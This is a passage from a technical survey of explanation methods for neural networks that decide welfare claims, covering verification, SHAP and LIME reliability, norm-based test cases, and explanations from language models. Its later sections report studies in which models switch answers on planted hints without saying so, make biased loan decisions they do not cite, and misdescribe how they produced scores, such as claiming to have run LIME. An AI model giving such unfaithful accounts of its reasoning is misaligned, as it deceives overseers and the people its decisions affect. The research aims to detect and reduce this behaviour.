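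| Network | Newer method | Earlier method |
|---|---|---|
| Digits, seven hidden layers of 200 neurons | Merging: 122 seconds | Deletion: 208 seconds |
| Everyday objects, two convolutional layers | Merging: 20 minutes | Deletion: 31 minutes |
| Traffic signs, two convolutional layers | Merging: 2.8 hours | Deletion: 6.5 hours |
| Digits, two hidden layers of 10 neurons | FAME: 225 pixels in 9 seconds | VeriX+: 280 pixels in 14 seconds |
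| Traffic signs, two small convolutional layers | FAME: 322 pixels in 7 seconds | VeriX+: 338 pixels in 185 seconds |

The largest network FAME handled was ResNet-2B, which has five convolutional layers and two residual blocks (groups of layers with a bypass around them). VeriX+, an improved version of VeriX, ran out of time or memory on it. FAME's main stage took about 32 minutes per image on a data-centre graphics processor and freed 476 of 1,024 pixels on average, while the reported average for the complete procedure was 241. Even with 476 pixels freed, more than half of the image remained in the explanation, which makes it of little use to a governor.

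All these networks are tiny by current standards. For language models, proofs so far cover only small parts of a model. *Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) verified a three-connection circuit in a modified model the size of GPT-2. The circuit closes quotation marks, and the verification covers 1,280 prompts. The paper does not aim to verify whole language models.

The welfare network is a more promising candidate because it has 64 inputs, compared with 784 for a digit. However, each check is harder when every free feature can take its full range, and the experiments in the table don't show how much harder. The office would have to try the method under a time limit.

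### A proof about the network and a proof about the claim

VeriX explains a prediction whether or not it is correct. Suppose the office's network had ignored patient type and distance, and otherwise followed the rule. The solver would correctly prove that eight features guarantee the claimant's approval. But the same eight values would also guarantee approval for a woman who has no right to the benefit because her husband is an in-patient 74 miles away.

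The governor therefore has to keep two statements apart:

these eight values → NetworkApproves(x)

these eight values → Eligible(x)

A solver can prove the first conclusion from the network's weights. The second is a claim about the norms, and here it is false. If someone loaded the sufficient set into the governor with the second conclusion instead of the first, the governor could derive a duty to pay people who are not entitled, and the derivation would show no sign of an error.

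Keeping the two statements separate lets the governor compare them. The governor's derivation for the 84-year-old needs ten facts, and the network's sufficient set has eight. The shorter set proves that the network would have approved her at any distance from the hospital, so the office can act on that before an ineligible claimant applies.

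## Checking an explanation before relying on it

An office that cannot get a proved sufficient set in time will have to work with feature scores, which, unlike a proved set, come with no guarantee about the network. The scores might change from one run to the next or misdescribe the network. They might also describe it correctly without revealing that it applies the wrong rule. The five checks below, roughly in order of effort, can catch some of these problems.

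| Check | What a bad result reveals | What a good result leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat the method on the same case | Chance decides part of the scores | The method may make the same mistake every time |
| Compare several methods with matching settings | At least one method misses something about the model | All of them may miss the same thing |
| Remove high-scoring features | The network depends on them less than the scores imply | Whether the network uses them correctly |
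| Retrain the network | Other features can do the same job, or the ranking was an accident of training | What the network already in use relies on |
| Run test cases built from the norms | The network has not learned a particular condition | Conditions that nobody tested |

### Repeating the method and comparing it with others

LIME and the sampling versions of SHAP draw altered cases at random, so the easiest check is to run them again with different random draws. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, computed SHAP scores 20 times for one neural network on a breast-cancer dataset, each time with 50 randomly chosen background cases. Of the 435 pairs of features, 47 changed order in more than a tenth of comparisons. With 200 background cases, 18 did. If scores vary between runs, a larger sample will often stabilize them.

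Small decisions about preparing the data can also change an explanation. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) compares explanations before and after grouping a numerical feature into intervals. In one setting, 94 per cent of cases had a large change in their SHAP scores while the predicted class stayed the same. For LIME, rerunning the method changed the ranking more than the grouping did. The changes affected the size of the scores more than which feature came top, so they would matter less to a governor that uses only the order.

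Repeating the computation won't reveal an error that a method makes every time, so researchers also replace the network's trained weights with random numbers and compute the scores again. If the scores hardly change, they cannot reflect anything the network learned. According to Sarpong and Commey, two methods for images, guided backpropagation and Deconvnet, fail this test, while plain gradients and Integrated Gradients pass it.

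Comparing methods is another check, but the results are hard to interpret. In 2022 Krishna and colleagues coined the term "disagreement problem" after finding the low correlations, mentioned earlier, between six methods. They also found that practitioners had no reliable way to decide which method to believe. Sarpong and Commey argue that a disagreement is informative about the model only to the extent that the methods share settings such as the reference and the treatment of absent features. The office should match these settings before checking whether the methods still disagree.

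More recent work keeps the method fixed and varies the model. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) applies SHAP to models whose predictions agree and finds that the explanations still differ by model type. Li (2026), in *All Explanations are Wrong, But Many Are Useful*, generated 10,000 credit scores from a simple formula with four factors and trained five accurate models on them. The formula itself gives credit utilization a SHAP score of 25 and delinquencies 24, but two of the five models reversed that order. This is mild evidence because the two factors were nearly tied, although the reversal occurred even with a very simple formula. SHAP may also have described each model correctly, because accurate models can differ from one another.

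People can also manipulate explanations deliberately, so the office should compute the scores itself instead of accepting them from a supplier.

### Removing features and retraining

Removal tests, such as the deletion test described earlier, check the scores against the network's behaviour. A variant keeps only the top-scoring features and measures how much of the output remains. Another test, called infidelity, makes many random alterations to the input and averages the squared difference between the fall in output that the scores predict and the fall that occurs. A low result means that the scores predict the network's behaviour well for that kind of alteration, though perhaps not for others.

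Hooker and colleagues raised a serious objection to removal tests, which Sarpong and Commey describe. Removal, like independent substitution in SHAP, can create inputs that never occur, and the output may fall for that reason alone. For instance, replacing an age with a random one could produce a nine-year-old with five paid contributions.

ROAR (remove and retrain) masks the top-scoring features throughout the data and trains a new network on what is left. It then trains another network with the same share of features masked at random. If the scores identified important features, masking those features should reduce accuracy much more than masking random ones. Because both networks are trained on masked data, their accuracy does not fall merely because masked inputs are unfamiliar.

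ROAR has a different weakness: it measures whether a task can be done without a feature, but the network already in use might still rely on that feature. In the welfare data, Bench-Capon found that four of the six conditions are enough to classify 98.95 per cent of ordinary cases correctly. Retraining without patient type and distance could therefore reduce accuracy very little, even if the office's current network used both.

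### Test cases built from the norms

Steging and colleagues built on Bench-Capon's tests from 1993 to develop a check that, unlike those so far, involves the eligibility rule. They compare it to unit testing, where programmers test one component of a program on inputs with known answers. To test the distance condition, they generate claimants who meet the other five conditions and vary only patient type and distance. Eligibility then depends on the distance condition alone, so a network can do well only if it has learned that condition.

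They trained networks on two kinds of data, both with half of the claimants eligible. In the ordinary data, each of the six conditions is the designated reason for refusal in a sixth of the ineligible cases, but the remaining values are random, so an ineligible claimant fails about four conditions on average. In the single-fault data, every ineligible claimant fails exactly one condition. Each training set had either 2,400 cases, as in 1993, or 50,000.

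The networks had one, two or three hidden layers, and Steging and colleagues repeated the data generation, training and testing 50 times. The distance test contains 40,000 claimants, half of them eligible, so a network that approved everyone would score 50 per cent. A similar test covers age and gender. In a follow-up experiment, Steging and colleagues applied SHAP to the networks and averaged the size of each feature's score over 500 ordinary test cases.

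The table gives accuracy in per cent for networks with one hidden layer. The larger networks did similarly.

| Training data | Ordinary test | Single-fault test | Age-gender test | Distance test | SHAP scores for patient type and distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,400 ordinary cases | 98.97 | 72.39 | 52.14 | 50.05 | Patient type outside the top 20, distance level with noise |
| 2,400 single-fault cases | 96.13 | 90.51 | 86.40 | 85.77 | High |
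| 50,000 ordinary cases | 99.80 | 80.98 | 60.22 | 64.44 | High |
| 50,000 single-fault cases | 99.64 | 98.53 | 98.51 | 97.17 | High |

The first network does very well on the ordinary test, but on the distance test it does no better than approving everyone, which is what Bench-Capon's networks had done in 1993. With the value ranges that Steging and colleagues used, a claimant with random values meets the other five conditions only about once in 190 times. A network that ignores distance will therefore still refuse nearly all the claimants who fail the distance condition, because they fail another condition too. Learning the distance condition would improve its accuracy on this data very little.

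The networks could learn the distance condition. When the researchers removed the noise features and reduced the rule to the age and distance conditions, networks trained on 50,000 ordinary cases reached about 98 per cent on the distance test. Training on single-fault data had a similar effect with the full rule. The tests are therefore also useful for repairs, because the office can use a bad result to work out what kind of training cases to add.

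Steging and colleagues also tried the method on a real area of law, the Dutch rules on when a person must repair damage they have caused. Ten yes/no features give 1,024 possible cases. Networks trained on 500 examples, which covered about 35 per cent of the possible cases, were 98 to 99 per cent accurate on ordinary test data. On a test of whether the act could be attributed to the person, they scored between 91 and 94 per cent, but answering "yes" every time would have scored 87.5 per cent. The network with three hidden layers gave the wrong answer in 87.5 per cent of the cases where the act could not be attributed to the person. Accuracy on a special test set should always be compared with the score from giving the same answer every time.

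Someone who knows the law has to choose the conditions and supply the correct answers, and Steging and colleagues do not yet have a general procedure for constructing the tests. A symbolic governor could help because it already stores the norms in logic. For each condition, a solver could generate claimants who meet all the other conditions, and the governor could derive the correct answers. This would not help with conditions that the norms leave vague or that people encoded incorrectly.

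### When the network uses the right features wrongly

In the row for 2,400 ordinary cases, SHAP exposed the problem, because anyone who knew the benefit could see that patient type was missing from the chart and that distance scored no higher than the noise features. SHAP also found most of the relevant features among 52 irrelevant ones, which is an achievement.

With 50,000 ordinary cases, the warning disappeared. Patient type and distance now scored highly, as did every other relevant feature except gender, which matters to few claimants. The network still got more than a third of the distance cases wrong, even though its chart looked like that of a network that had learned the rule. Steging and colleagues conclude that the network uses patient type and distance, but incorrectly.

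Comparing SHAP with LIME would not have helped, because the researchers examined ten LIME explanations for each combination of network and training data, 120 in all, and found nothing that contradicted SHAP. The explanation for a single claimant can also differ from the average. Patient type and distance ranked highly across the 500 cases but had little impact in the 84-year-old's explanation.

A model can use the right features but apply the wrong rule. In the earlier hand calculation, the two yes/no inputs, "in-patient" and "within 50 miles", must match for the true condition to hold. A second model, invented for this example, instead awards half a point for each "no". The table shows both models' outputs and Shapley values, with the value for patient type before the value for distance.

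| Claimant's situation | True condition: output | True condition: scores | Twin: output | Twin: scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Out-patient, 50 miles or more | 1 | 0.25, 0.25 | 1 | 0.25, 0.25 |
| In-patient, 50 miles or more | 0 | −0.25, −0.25 | 0.5 | −0.25, 0.25 |
| Out-patient, under 50 miles | 0 | −0.25, −0.25 | 0.5 | 0.25, −0.25 |
| In-patient, under 50 miles | 1 | 0.25, 0.25 | 0 | −0.25, −0.25 |

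The two models give the same output and the same scores for the 84-year-old in the first row, so a governor that received only her scores could not determine which model had approved her. Yet the twin wrongly refuses the benefit to the spouse of a nearby in-patient.

Averaging over many claimants does not distinguish the two models if the chart shows only the size of the scores. Every score in the table is either 0.25 or −0.25, so both models would produce identical bars. Something similar may have happened with Steging's network, although nobody has shown that it learned the twin's rule specifically.

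Other checks can distinguish the two models. Under the true condition, being an out-patient counts for the claimant at 74 miles and against her at 20. In the twin it always counts in her favour, so a chart that kept the signs and compared near and distant claimants would show the difference. A removal test, which replaces the patient type with a random one, also distinguishes them. Based on the scores, the 84-year-old's output should fall by 0.25 on average. The twin's output falls by exactly that much, while the true condition's falls by 0.5. An even quicker check is to use a single test case built from the norms, the spouse of a nearby in-patient.

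### What scores cannot tell us about a change

The twin is one counterexample for one claimant. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques et al., 2022) proves that similar counterexamples exist very widely. The paper considers a user who sees a feature's score and wants to know what the model would do if that feature changed, such as whether a little more capital would lower the claimant's chance of approval.

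Their main theorem covers scoring methods that are complete and linear, including SHAP and Integrated Gradients. A method is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the model's output and its reference value. It is linear if, whenever a model is a sum of separate functions of single features, each feature gets the score that its own function would get alone.

The theorem also assumes that some reference cases lie outside the range of changes the user is asking about. This is usually true, because the reference is often the whole training set or a blank input. The second assumption is that the possible models include ones that behave in any chosen way near the case and are piecewise linear elsewhere. Neural networks of moderate size can do this.

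Suppose the user has to decide between two behaviours, such as "more capital makes no difference" and "more capital lowers the output". Specificity is the probability of correctly recognizing the first behaviour, and sensitivity is the probability of correctly recognizing the second, each taken for the worst possible model. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that, for any way of deciding from the score alone,

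specificity + sensitivity ≤ 1

Tossing a coin achieves a total of exactly 1, so in the worst case the score adds nothing.

The proof works by changing the model's output far from the case, which allows any behaviour near the case to be combined with any score. In an invented example, capital is the only feature and is spread evenly from £0 to £10,000. One model approves everyone with less than £3,000. Another approves everyone with less than £1,600 and, implausibly, everyone with more than £8,600. Both approve 30 per cent of people, and both approve the claimant with £1,569, so capital scores 1 − 0.3 = 0.7 in each. Under the first model she could save another £1,400 and keep the benefit, but under the second she would lose it if she saved another £50.

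Bilodeau and colleagues ran experiments to check whether scores also fail on the networks people actually train, which a worst-case theorem does not show. They used five tabular and three image datasets, with ten networks for each. They tested whether the scores could be used to predict if raising a feature would raise the output, and if the output was sensitive to the feature at all. SHAP and Integrated Gradients did little better than guessing in almost every experiment. Simple gradients, SmoothGrad (an averaged version of them), and LIME sometimes did much better on tabular data. On images, every method did about as well as guessing.

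Despite the theorem, all these methods recover the behaviour of a linear model, and a gradient reliably answers questions about a sufficiently small change. A user with a precise question can also test the model directly by running many altered cases. Bilodeau and colleagues give the example of checking whether a model is influenced by ten pixels where a watermark might appear on an image. If the model's output cannot change too abruptly, about 20,000 runs are enough to detect an influence above 1 per cent more than 90 per cent of the time, without false alarms. The number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of features, so this approach suits narrow questions best.

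The theorem as stated covers numerical features such as capital and distance, and the twin model shows the same for yes/no answers. In both cases, the benefits office can answer its many narrow questions by altering the claim and running the network again. It should not use a score to predict what the network would do for a different claimant. The theorem does not settle whether a high score is still a good hint about which fact the governor should try first.

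### When correlated features trade places

Another impossibility theorem, from 2026, concerns features that carry much the same information. Caraker and colleagues describe the earlier theorem as proving that completeness and linearity cannot coexist. That is a misreading, since SHAP has both, but their own result doesn't depend on it. They ask whether a ranking of features by overall importance can have three properties:

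- It is faithful if it puts one feature above another whenever the model's scores do.
- It is stable if it stays the same when someone retrains the model.
- It is complete if it puts every pair of features in order, with no ties. This is a different use of the word from Bilodeau's.

No feature ranking can be faithful, stable and complete if two trained models can score a pair of correlated features in opposite orders. Suppose one model scores income above savings, and a retrained version scores savings above income. A complete ranking has to put one of them first, say income. A stable ranking then keeps income first for both models, but a faithful ranking has to put savings first for the retrained model.

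Caraker and colleagues checked the proof in Lean, a programming language for verifying mathematics. The core theorem assumes only that the two opposing models exist. The whole project contains 305 verified theorems and lemmas based on 16 axioms, and translating it into Lean exposed two logical inconsistencies in the original axioms. The core theorem's proof is so short that few readers would have doubted its logic without this check. How often retrained models reverse their rankings matters much more, and a proof checker cannot measure that.

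The evidence suggests that correlated features often swap places when a model is retrained. Caraker and colleagues trained 20 models on each of 77 public datasets, changing only the random seed. In 68 per cent of the datasets, at least one correlated pair of features swapped places in more than a tenth of the models. The rate was 35 per cent for datasets with fewer than 20 features and 93 per cent for the rest. In the breast-cancer data, two measurements of tumour size with a correlation of 0.98 swapped places in 48 per cent of comparisons, close to the 50 per cent expected by chance.

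Correlated features swap places only if they are also about equally useful to the model. A set of 32,581 real loans contained three correlated pairs, including a borrower's age and the length of their credit history, but none of them swapped places because one feature in each pair was clearly more important than the other.

In a simulation with 10,000 loan applications and five correlated types of income, Caraker and colleagues trained 25 models. Of the 6,602 applicants refused, 43.2 per cent had a different top reason for refusal depending on the model. Salary and bonus swapped most often. A lender could retrain its model overnight and give the same applicant a different main reason, even though both explanations were faithful.

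Their remedy is to train at least 25 models and average the scores, reporting a tie where two features are interchangeable. On artificial data, this cut the rate of swaps from 16–19 per cent to under 4 per cent. Averaging over 25 models is not always enough, as the two tumour measurements still swapped places 29.8 per cent of the time.

Averaging suits a researcher who wants to know which features matter in general, but not a governor, which has to deal with a particular network's decision. The average might give salary and bonus equal weight even if the network in use relied almost entirely on salary. For questions about a specific model, Caraker and colleagues themselves recommend reporting that model's own scores with a warning about instability. The benefits office could pass on the scores from its current network and mark correlated features as a group. The governor could then try all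 the facts in the group together, without treating their order as meaningful.

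## Explaining decisions made by language models

So far, the benefits office has used a network that reads 64 named columns. Suppose the office instead gives the claimant's letter to a large language model, a neural network that reads and writes text, and asks whether to pay. The input features are now tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and a token often means little without its neighbours. For example, "50" could be part of a distance, a sum of money or a house number. Many current models also write pages of reasoning before a one-word decision, so the office has to choose whether to explain the decision or the reasoning.

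The model can generate reasons in the governor's own vocabulary. For example, "Refused, because the claimant lives 40 miles away and her husband is an out-patient" translates almost directly into two facts and a condition. This is more convenient than the output of any scoring method, but it may not describe what led to the refusal. Besides such self-explanations, the office could use token attribution, or methods that read the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally while processing the text.

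| Source | What a reasoner would receive | Access to the model | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token attribution | Signed scores for words, which a program can add up by sentence | Internals for the fastest methods, many queries for others | Someone must still match each passage to a predicate |
| Self-explanation | A sentence naming a condition, or a list of factors | Ordinary use | It can omit real influences and name false ones |
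| Activation reading | Answers about the model's internal state, or a graph of labelled internal features | Internals | The answers and labels can be wrong |

### Scoring the words in a letter

Shapley values work for text if each word or sentence counts as a player, but computing them takes a lot of processing. *llmSHAP* (2025) points out that every altered prompt needs its own run, which for a reasoning model includes all the reasoning. The same prompt can also produce different answers on different runs. Reusing the first answer to each prompt preserves the mathematical guarantees. Averaging over repeated runs makes the scores steadier, but they may no longer add up to the output.

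Words in the input can also affect a decision indirectly. The distance in the letter, for example, may influence the reasoning the model writes, which then influences the decision. *Tracing the Evidence* (2026) therefore argues that attribution for generated text must account for the tokens the model has already written.

Liang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *DeltaTrace*, handle this by scoring the whole response, reasoning included. They keep the response fixed and compare its log-probability under two prompts:

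ΔF = log p(response | letter) − log p(response | letter with the chosen words masked)

A positive ΔF means that the masked words made this response more likely. DeltaTrace then divides ΔF among the words by working backwards through the network. It uses the slope of the straight line between the two runs because ordinary gradients would fail here, as they did on Sundararajan and colleagues' flat-topped function. If x goes from 0 to 2 and the output from 0 to 1, the slope is 1/2, and 1/2 × 2 recovers the full change of 1. The word scores add up to ΔF, so a program can total them by sentence. It might find, for example, that the sentence about the hospital supported the refusal while the one about savings opposed it.

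Liang and colleagues compared seven methods on 13 retrieval and reasoning tasks, using the language model Qwen3-8B. DeltaTrace had the best score in a deletion test on ten of the tasks. On mathematics problems it scored 0.23, against 0.35 for the next best method (lower is better). It needs only two forward passes and one backward pass, but it requires access to the model's internals, so an office that rents its model from a supplier could not use it.

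Scoring only the word "refused" would probably mislead the office, because the written reasoning stays in place when the letter is masked. If the reasoning already ends with "so the claim fails", the model can predict "refused" without the letter, and the distance would get little credit. Wei, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026), in *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, address this problem by scoring how much each step of the reasoning contributes to later steps and to the answer. A reasoner could use those scores to find the steps that mattered and ignore the rest.

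### Reading the model's activations

An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. The office could ask it, "Is the model treating the husband as an in-patient?" and get a yes or no that matches one of the governor's predicates.

Activation oracles' answers are not yet reliable enough to enter as facts. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) describes blind spots, in which the activations contain a concept that the oracle does not report. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) finds that an oracle's stated confidence is a poor guide to whether it is right. It is also unclear whether oracles improve on asking the model directly. In an informal test in *Activation Oracles* (2025), a model described a film and got three of fourteen details wrong. The oracle flagged three statements, two of which were errors.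 Asking the model follow-up questions worked about as well, though one film description is very little evidence either way.

Circuit tracing replaces parts of the model with a more readable approximation and produces a graph with weighted arrows from input words through internal features to the output (*Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy*, 2026). Each arrow's weight is the activation of the feature it leaves, multiplied by that feature's influence on the next one. *ADAG* (2026) automates the labelling by having one language model propose a description for each group of features and another score it. A governor could look for a path from "out-patient" to "refuse" in such a graph, but the path would describe the approximation rather than the original model, and its labels would be another model's guesses.

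### The entity-resolution study

*Can we trust LLM Self-Explanations for Entity Resolution?* (Teofili, Firmani and colleagues, June 2026) is the most direct comparison of self-explanations with post-hoc methods. It tests ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.6 Sonnet and the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B on entity resolution, the task of deciding whether two records, such as two listings for a Nikon camera, describe the same thing. Like a welfare claim, each case has named fields and a yes-or-no answer.

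The researchers used ten datasets. Seven came from public benchmarks and covered products, beers, restaurants, cameras and watches. The other three were fictional books, fictional car parts, and a stress test with 105 text fields per record. These were synthetic, so that the models could not have seen them in training. Each model gave its answer, a score for every field or word, and a counterfactual pair of records. The researchers tried a plain prompt, a prompt asking for step-by-step reasoning, and one with ten worked examples.

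The comparison used three post-hoc methods: LEMON, a relative of LIME; CERTA, which copies values from a third record until the answer flips; and MINUN, which searches for the shortest edit that flips the answer.

Teofili and colleagues measured faithfulness with a deletion test. They removed the top-scoring 10 per cent of features, then 20 per cent, and so on up to 90 per cent, and calculated the area under the curve of the model's accuracy (as an F1 score). A lower faithfulness score is better because it means that accuracy fell faster. Validity is the share of counterfactuals that reverse the model's answer, so higher is better.

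| Measure | Self-explanations | Post-hoc and hybrid methods |
|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness, whole fields (lower is better) | 0.15 to 0.32 | Below 0.1 |
| Faithfulness, single words (lower is better) | 0.13 to 0.31 | Below 0.1 |
| Validity, whole fields (higher is better) | 0.63 to 0.81 | 0.82 to 1 |
| Validity, single words (higher is better) | Similar or lower | 0.67 to 1 |

Both measures suit the post-hoc methods, which alter features and observe how the answer changes. CERTA's perfect validity is close to guaranteed, since its counterfactuals come from alterations that have already flipped the answer. *From Plausible to Actionable* (Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues, 2026) raises a broader objection to removal tests on language models. A model may ignore the missing words and answer from stored knowledge, or change its answer because a comma was removed. Such noise affects every explanation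 method, however, so it hardly accounts for the gap. The validity result is also hard to dismiss, because the field changes that models proposed to reverse their own answers failed between 19 and 37 per cent of the time.

The self-explanations also depended on the prompt. For Claude and Llama, the rank correlation between feature rankings from two prompts was often between 0 and 0.5, and for ChatGPT-5 it averaged about 0.6. Worked examples generally helped, though much less for Claude.

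Teofili and colleagues then asked the models how they had arrived at their scores. Claude described a rough comparison of fields and said it had not run a formal method. ChatGPT-5 usually claimed to have run LIME and gave the formula for the neighbourhood, but some of its replies called the numbers "illustrative placeholders". Llama's descriptions varied from record to record. A governor that received ChatGPT-5's scores along with the claim about LIME would have had a wrong account of how they were produced.

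Self-explanations were still useful as hints. The researchers' hybrid method, Ellmer, collects the top features from all three prompts, keeps the ones named most often, and runs a post-hoc method on those alone. If those features account for too little of the total score, it adds more. Ellmer came close to the post-hoc methods in quality. The paper's abstract reports a cost saving of up to tenfold, while its results section reports ten- to a hundredfold. A wrong hint can make Ellmer search longer or miss a feature, but it can't produce a false score, because the post-hoc method still measures every feature Ellmer reports.

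### Does written reasoning mention what changed the answer?

Reasoning written before the answer could be more faithful than a list of scores requested along with the answer, since the model may use the reasoning to reach its answer. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) distinguishes faithful reasoning, in which the prompt influences the answer through the written steps, from reasoning in which the prompt also influences the answer directly. In the second case, the steps can look complete without mentioning what decided the answer. According to evidence summarised in *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026), reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to do the task. A claim with six simple conditions may not be hard enough for the model to need written reasoning.

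Researchers test for the direct route by asking a question first without and then with a hint that points to a wrong answer. When the model switches to that answer, they check whether its reasoning acknowledges the hint. In 2025, Chen and colleagues found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint 25 per cent of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39 per cent.

*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) extended the test to 12 open-weight reasoning models. They answered 498 multiple-choice questions with six kinds of hint, and a hint changed the answer in 10,276 cases. The reasoning acknowledged the hint in 69.7 per cent of those cases, ranging from 39.7 per cent for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 per cent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Model size explained almost none of the variation.

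| Hint | Acknowledged when it changed the answer |
|---|---|
| The model supposedly gave this answer before | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believes it | 53.9% |
| Hidden tags in the question contain it | 69.9% |
| The automatic grader expects it | 77.7% |
| Someone obtained it by unauthorised access | 79.4% |

These rates depend heavily on the set-up. DeepSeek-R1 reached 74.8 per cent in Young's study, almost double the earlier figure, probably in part because the hints were more explicit. With a different automatic judge, the overall rate was 82.6 per cent instead of 69.7.

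The final answers were far less informative than the reasoning. In a rough keyword count, about 87.5 per cent of the reasoning texts mentioned the hint, compared with 28.6 per cent of the answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93 per cent and zero. An office that passes only the final answer to its governor would therefore discard much of the useful evidence. Some suppliers may not provide the reasoning at all.

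Planted hints, such as a statement that a Stanford professor supports the claim, are artificial and would appear in few real claims. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) looks for ordinary influences on hiring, loan and university admission decisions. Its program has a language model propose factors that might matter, writes two versions of each application that differ in one factor, and compares the decisions. The program reports a factor if the difference is statistically significant and the reasoning cites the factor in at most 30 per cent of the cases where the decision changed.

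All seven models tested had hidden influences on their decisions, most of which shifted approval rates by between 2 and 6 percentage points. In one loan case, adding a sentence about the applicant's religion changed Claude Sonnet 4's decision from refusal to approval. The model didn't cite religion in either response, but it called the same debt-to-income ratio too high when it refused the loan and acceptable when it approved it. Across 2,500 applications, the model approved members of minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often, and it cited religion in only 12.4 per cent of the cases where its decision flipped.

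This result is awkward for a governor. The governor would hold a rule about debt ratios, and if the norm left room for judgement, it could use that rule to construct a respectable derivation for either response. The models in both studies are at least several months old, and newer ones may have different rates. The method still applies to newer models because it needs only pairs of applications and the ability to query the model.

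### Training models to name their influences

Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026), in *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*, used the same kind of paired test as a training signal. One of their examples asks why Jordan stayed late to finish a colleague's report. Suppose the model answers "to be helpful", but switches to "to take credit" when the text says that Jordan "secretly" stayed late. A faithful explanation of the second answer should mention the word "secretly". If the word had not changed the answer, the explanation should leave it out. The reward is

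r = 1 if (the explanation mentions the insertion) ⇔ (the insertion changed the answer), otherwise 0

The researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3-8B on inserted words or on hints such as a teacher's opinion. Half the training cases contained an influential insertion, so a model that always or never mentioned it would be right only half the time. They measured the correlation between an insertion's influence and the model's mention of it, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect match. The correlation began near zero and rose to 0.54 for Llama and 0.40 for Qwen on inserted words, and to 0.66 and 0.61 on hints. It also persisted on unfamiliar datasets.

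Teaching the models to predict "yes" or "no" when asked whether an insertion had changed their answer worked about as well as a prediction exercise. But those models still failed to mention the influence when they explained their answers, so detecting an influence and disclosing it seem to need separate training.

The gains carried over poorly to other kinds of influence. Llama trained on inserted words reached only 0.18 on hints, and the other combinations showed even less transfer. A model trained to disclose the influence of a teacher's opinion may therefore still fail to disclose the influence of a claimant's spelling. Cheah and colleagues also recorded which insertions were influential before training began and did not update the record. Since the models' decisions could change during training, part of the improvement may come from decisions moving towards the old record. *Introspective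 Coupling* (2026) reports a somewhat reassuring result from a related experiment, in which explanations followed the model's changed behaviour even though the training labels stayed the same.

A more recent format, from *Did the Model Use That?* (2026), would be easier for a governor to read. The model ends its response with a line meant to list the pieces of information it relied on, which a program can compare with the governor's facts without interpreting free text. The paper counts an omission when the line leaves out an influential piece and a false attribution when it includes one that had no influence. A model that lists everything, nothing or a random selection scores 0.5. Training on counterfactual cases improved the models' scores.

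### The case for imperfect explanations

An explanation can mislead in some cases and still be informative on average. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, measured how well other language models could predict a model's answer to a slightly different case, first without its explanation and then with it. The improvement counts as a share of the possible improvement:

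gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If accuracy rises from 80 to 86 per cent, for instance, the gain is 6 of a possible 20 points, or 30 per cent. Across 18 models and 7,000 pairs of cases, on subjects such as heart disease, income and moral dilemmas, each model's average gain was between 11 and 37 per cent. For the best models, the explanations corrected about a third of the wrong predictions.

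Much of this benefit does not depend on self-knowledge. When Mayne and colleagues replaced a model's explanation with one from a different model that had given the same answer, the gain fell by only 2 to 4 percentage points, from roughly 30–36 per cent to 28–33. Self-explanations kept this small advantage in all five model families, which suggests that the models have some access to their own workings. Dhaini, Dejl and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?*, found something similar when they added explanations to prompts as worked examples. Explanations from an outside model often raised accuracy, while choosing the more faithful self-explanations brought only small average gains.

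Between 5 and 15 per cent of the self-explanations in Mayne's study misled every model that tried to use them. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car continue towards four men instead of swerving into four women, and cited a principle of not taking active measures. It swerved when the genders were reversed. A governor that held this principle would still have readily found a derivation for the first decision. Moral dilemmas also had the lowest average gain of the seven datasets, at 6 per cent compared with 43 per cent for diabetes, which is discouraging for a program meant to handle norms.

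Herrewijnen and colleagues would treat self-explanations as arguments for people to evaluate, but insist that acting on an unfaithful one is unsafe. A governor can therefore use self-explanations, like sampled sufficient sets, as hints about where to look, but never as premises.

### Testing a stated reason before the governor uses it

Suppose the 84-year-old claimant lived 40 miles from the hospital instead of 74, with everything else unchanged. The language model refuses her claim and writes that an out-patient's spouse must live at least 50 miles away. This reason matches the rule, so a governor would readily accept it. Before passing the reason on, the office can edit the letter and ask the model again.

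| Edited letter | Expected if the stated reason is right | What a different result would mean |
|---|---|---|
| 74 miles, still an out-patient | Approval | Something other than distance is enough for a refusal |
| 40 miles, now an in-patient | Approval | The model isn't applying the link between distance and patient type |
| 40 miles, out-patient, spelling corrected | Refusal | Her spelling influences the decision |

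The first edit tests the distance itself. The third tests for a realistic influence that the explanation left out. Arcuschin and colleagues found that two models approved formally written loan applications 3 to 4 percentage points more often, without citing the tone. An effect that small would not show up in one letter, so the office would have to test for it across many claims.

The office should test each version in a new conversation. An earlier refusal, if still visible, may influence the next answer, and Young's models acknowledged a supposed earlier answer less than any other hint. The office should also ask several times, because a single changed answer could be chance. It must edit every clue to the distance, since changing the figure to "74 miles" is not enough if the letter still describes a half-hour bus ride.

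If the model approves the claim at 74 miles on nearly every run, the office can pass "distance" and "out-patient" to the governor as the first facts to look up in the case file. If the model keeps refusing, the office should discard the stated reason. The governor can still confirm from the file that a claimant at 40 miles isn't entitled, so this refusal stands. But the same model would also refuse her at 74 miles, when she is entitled to the benefit.

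## Turning features into facts and rules a reasoner can read

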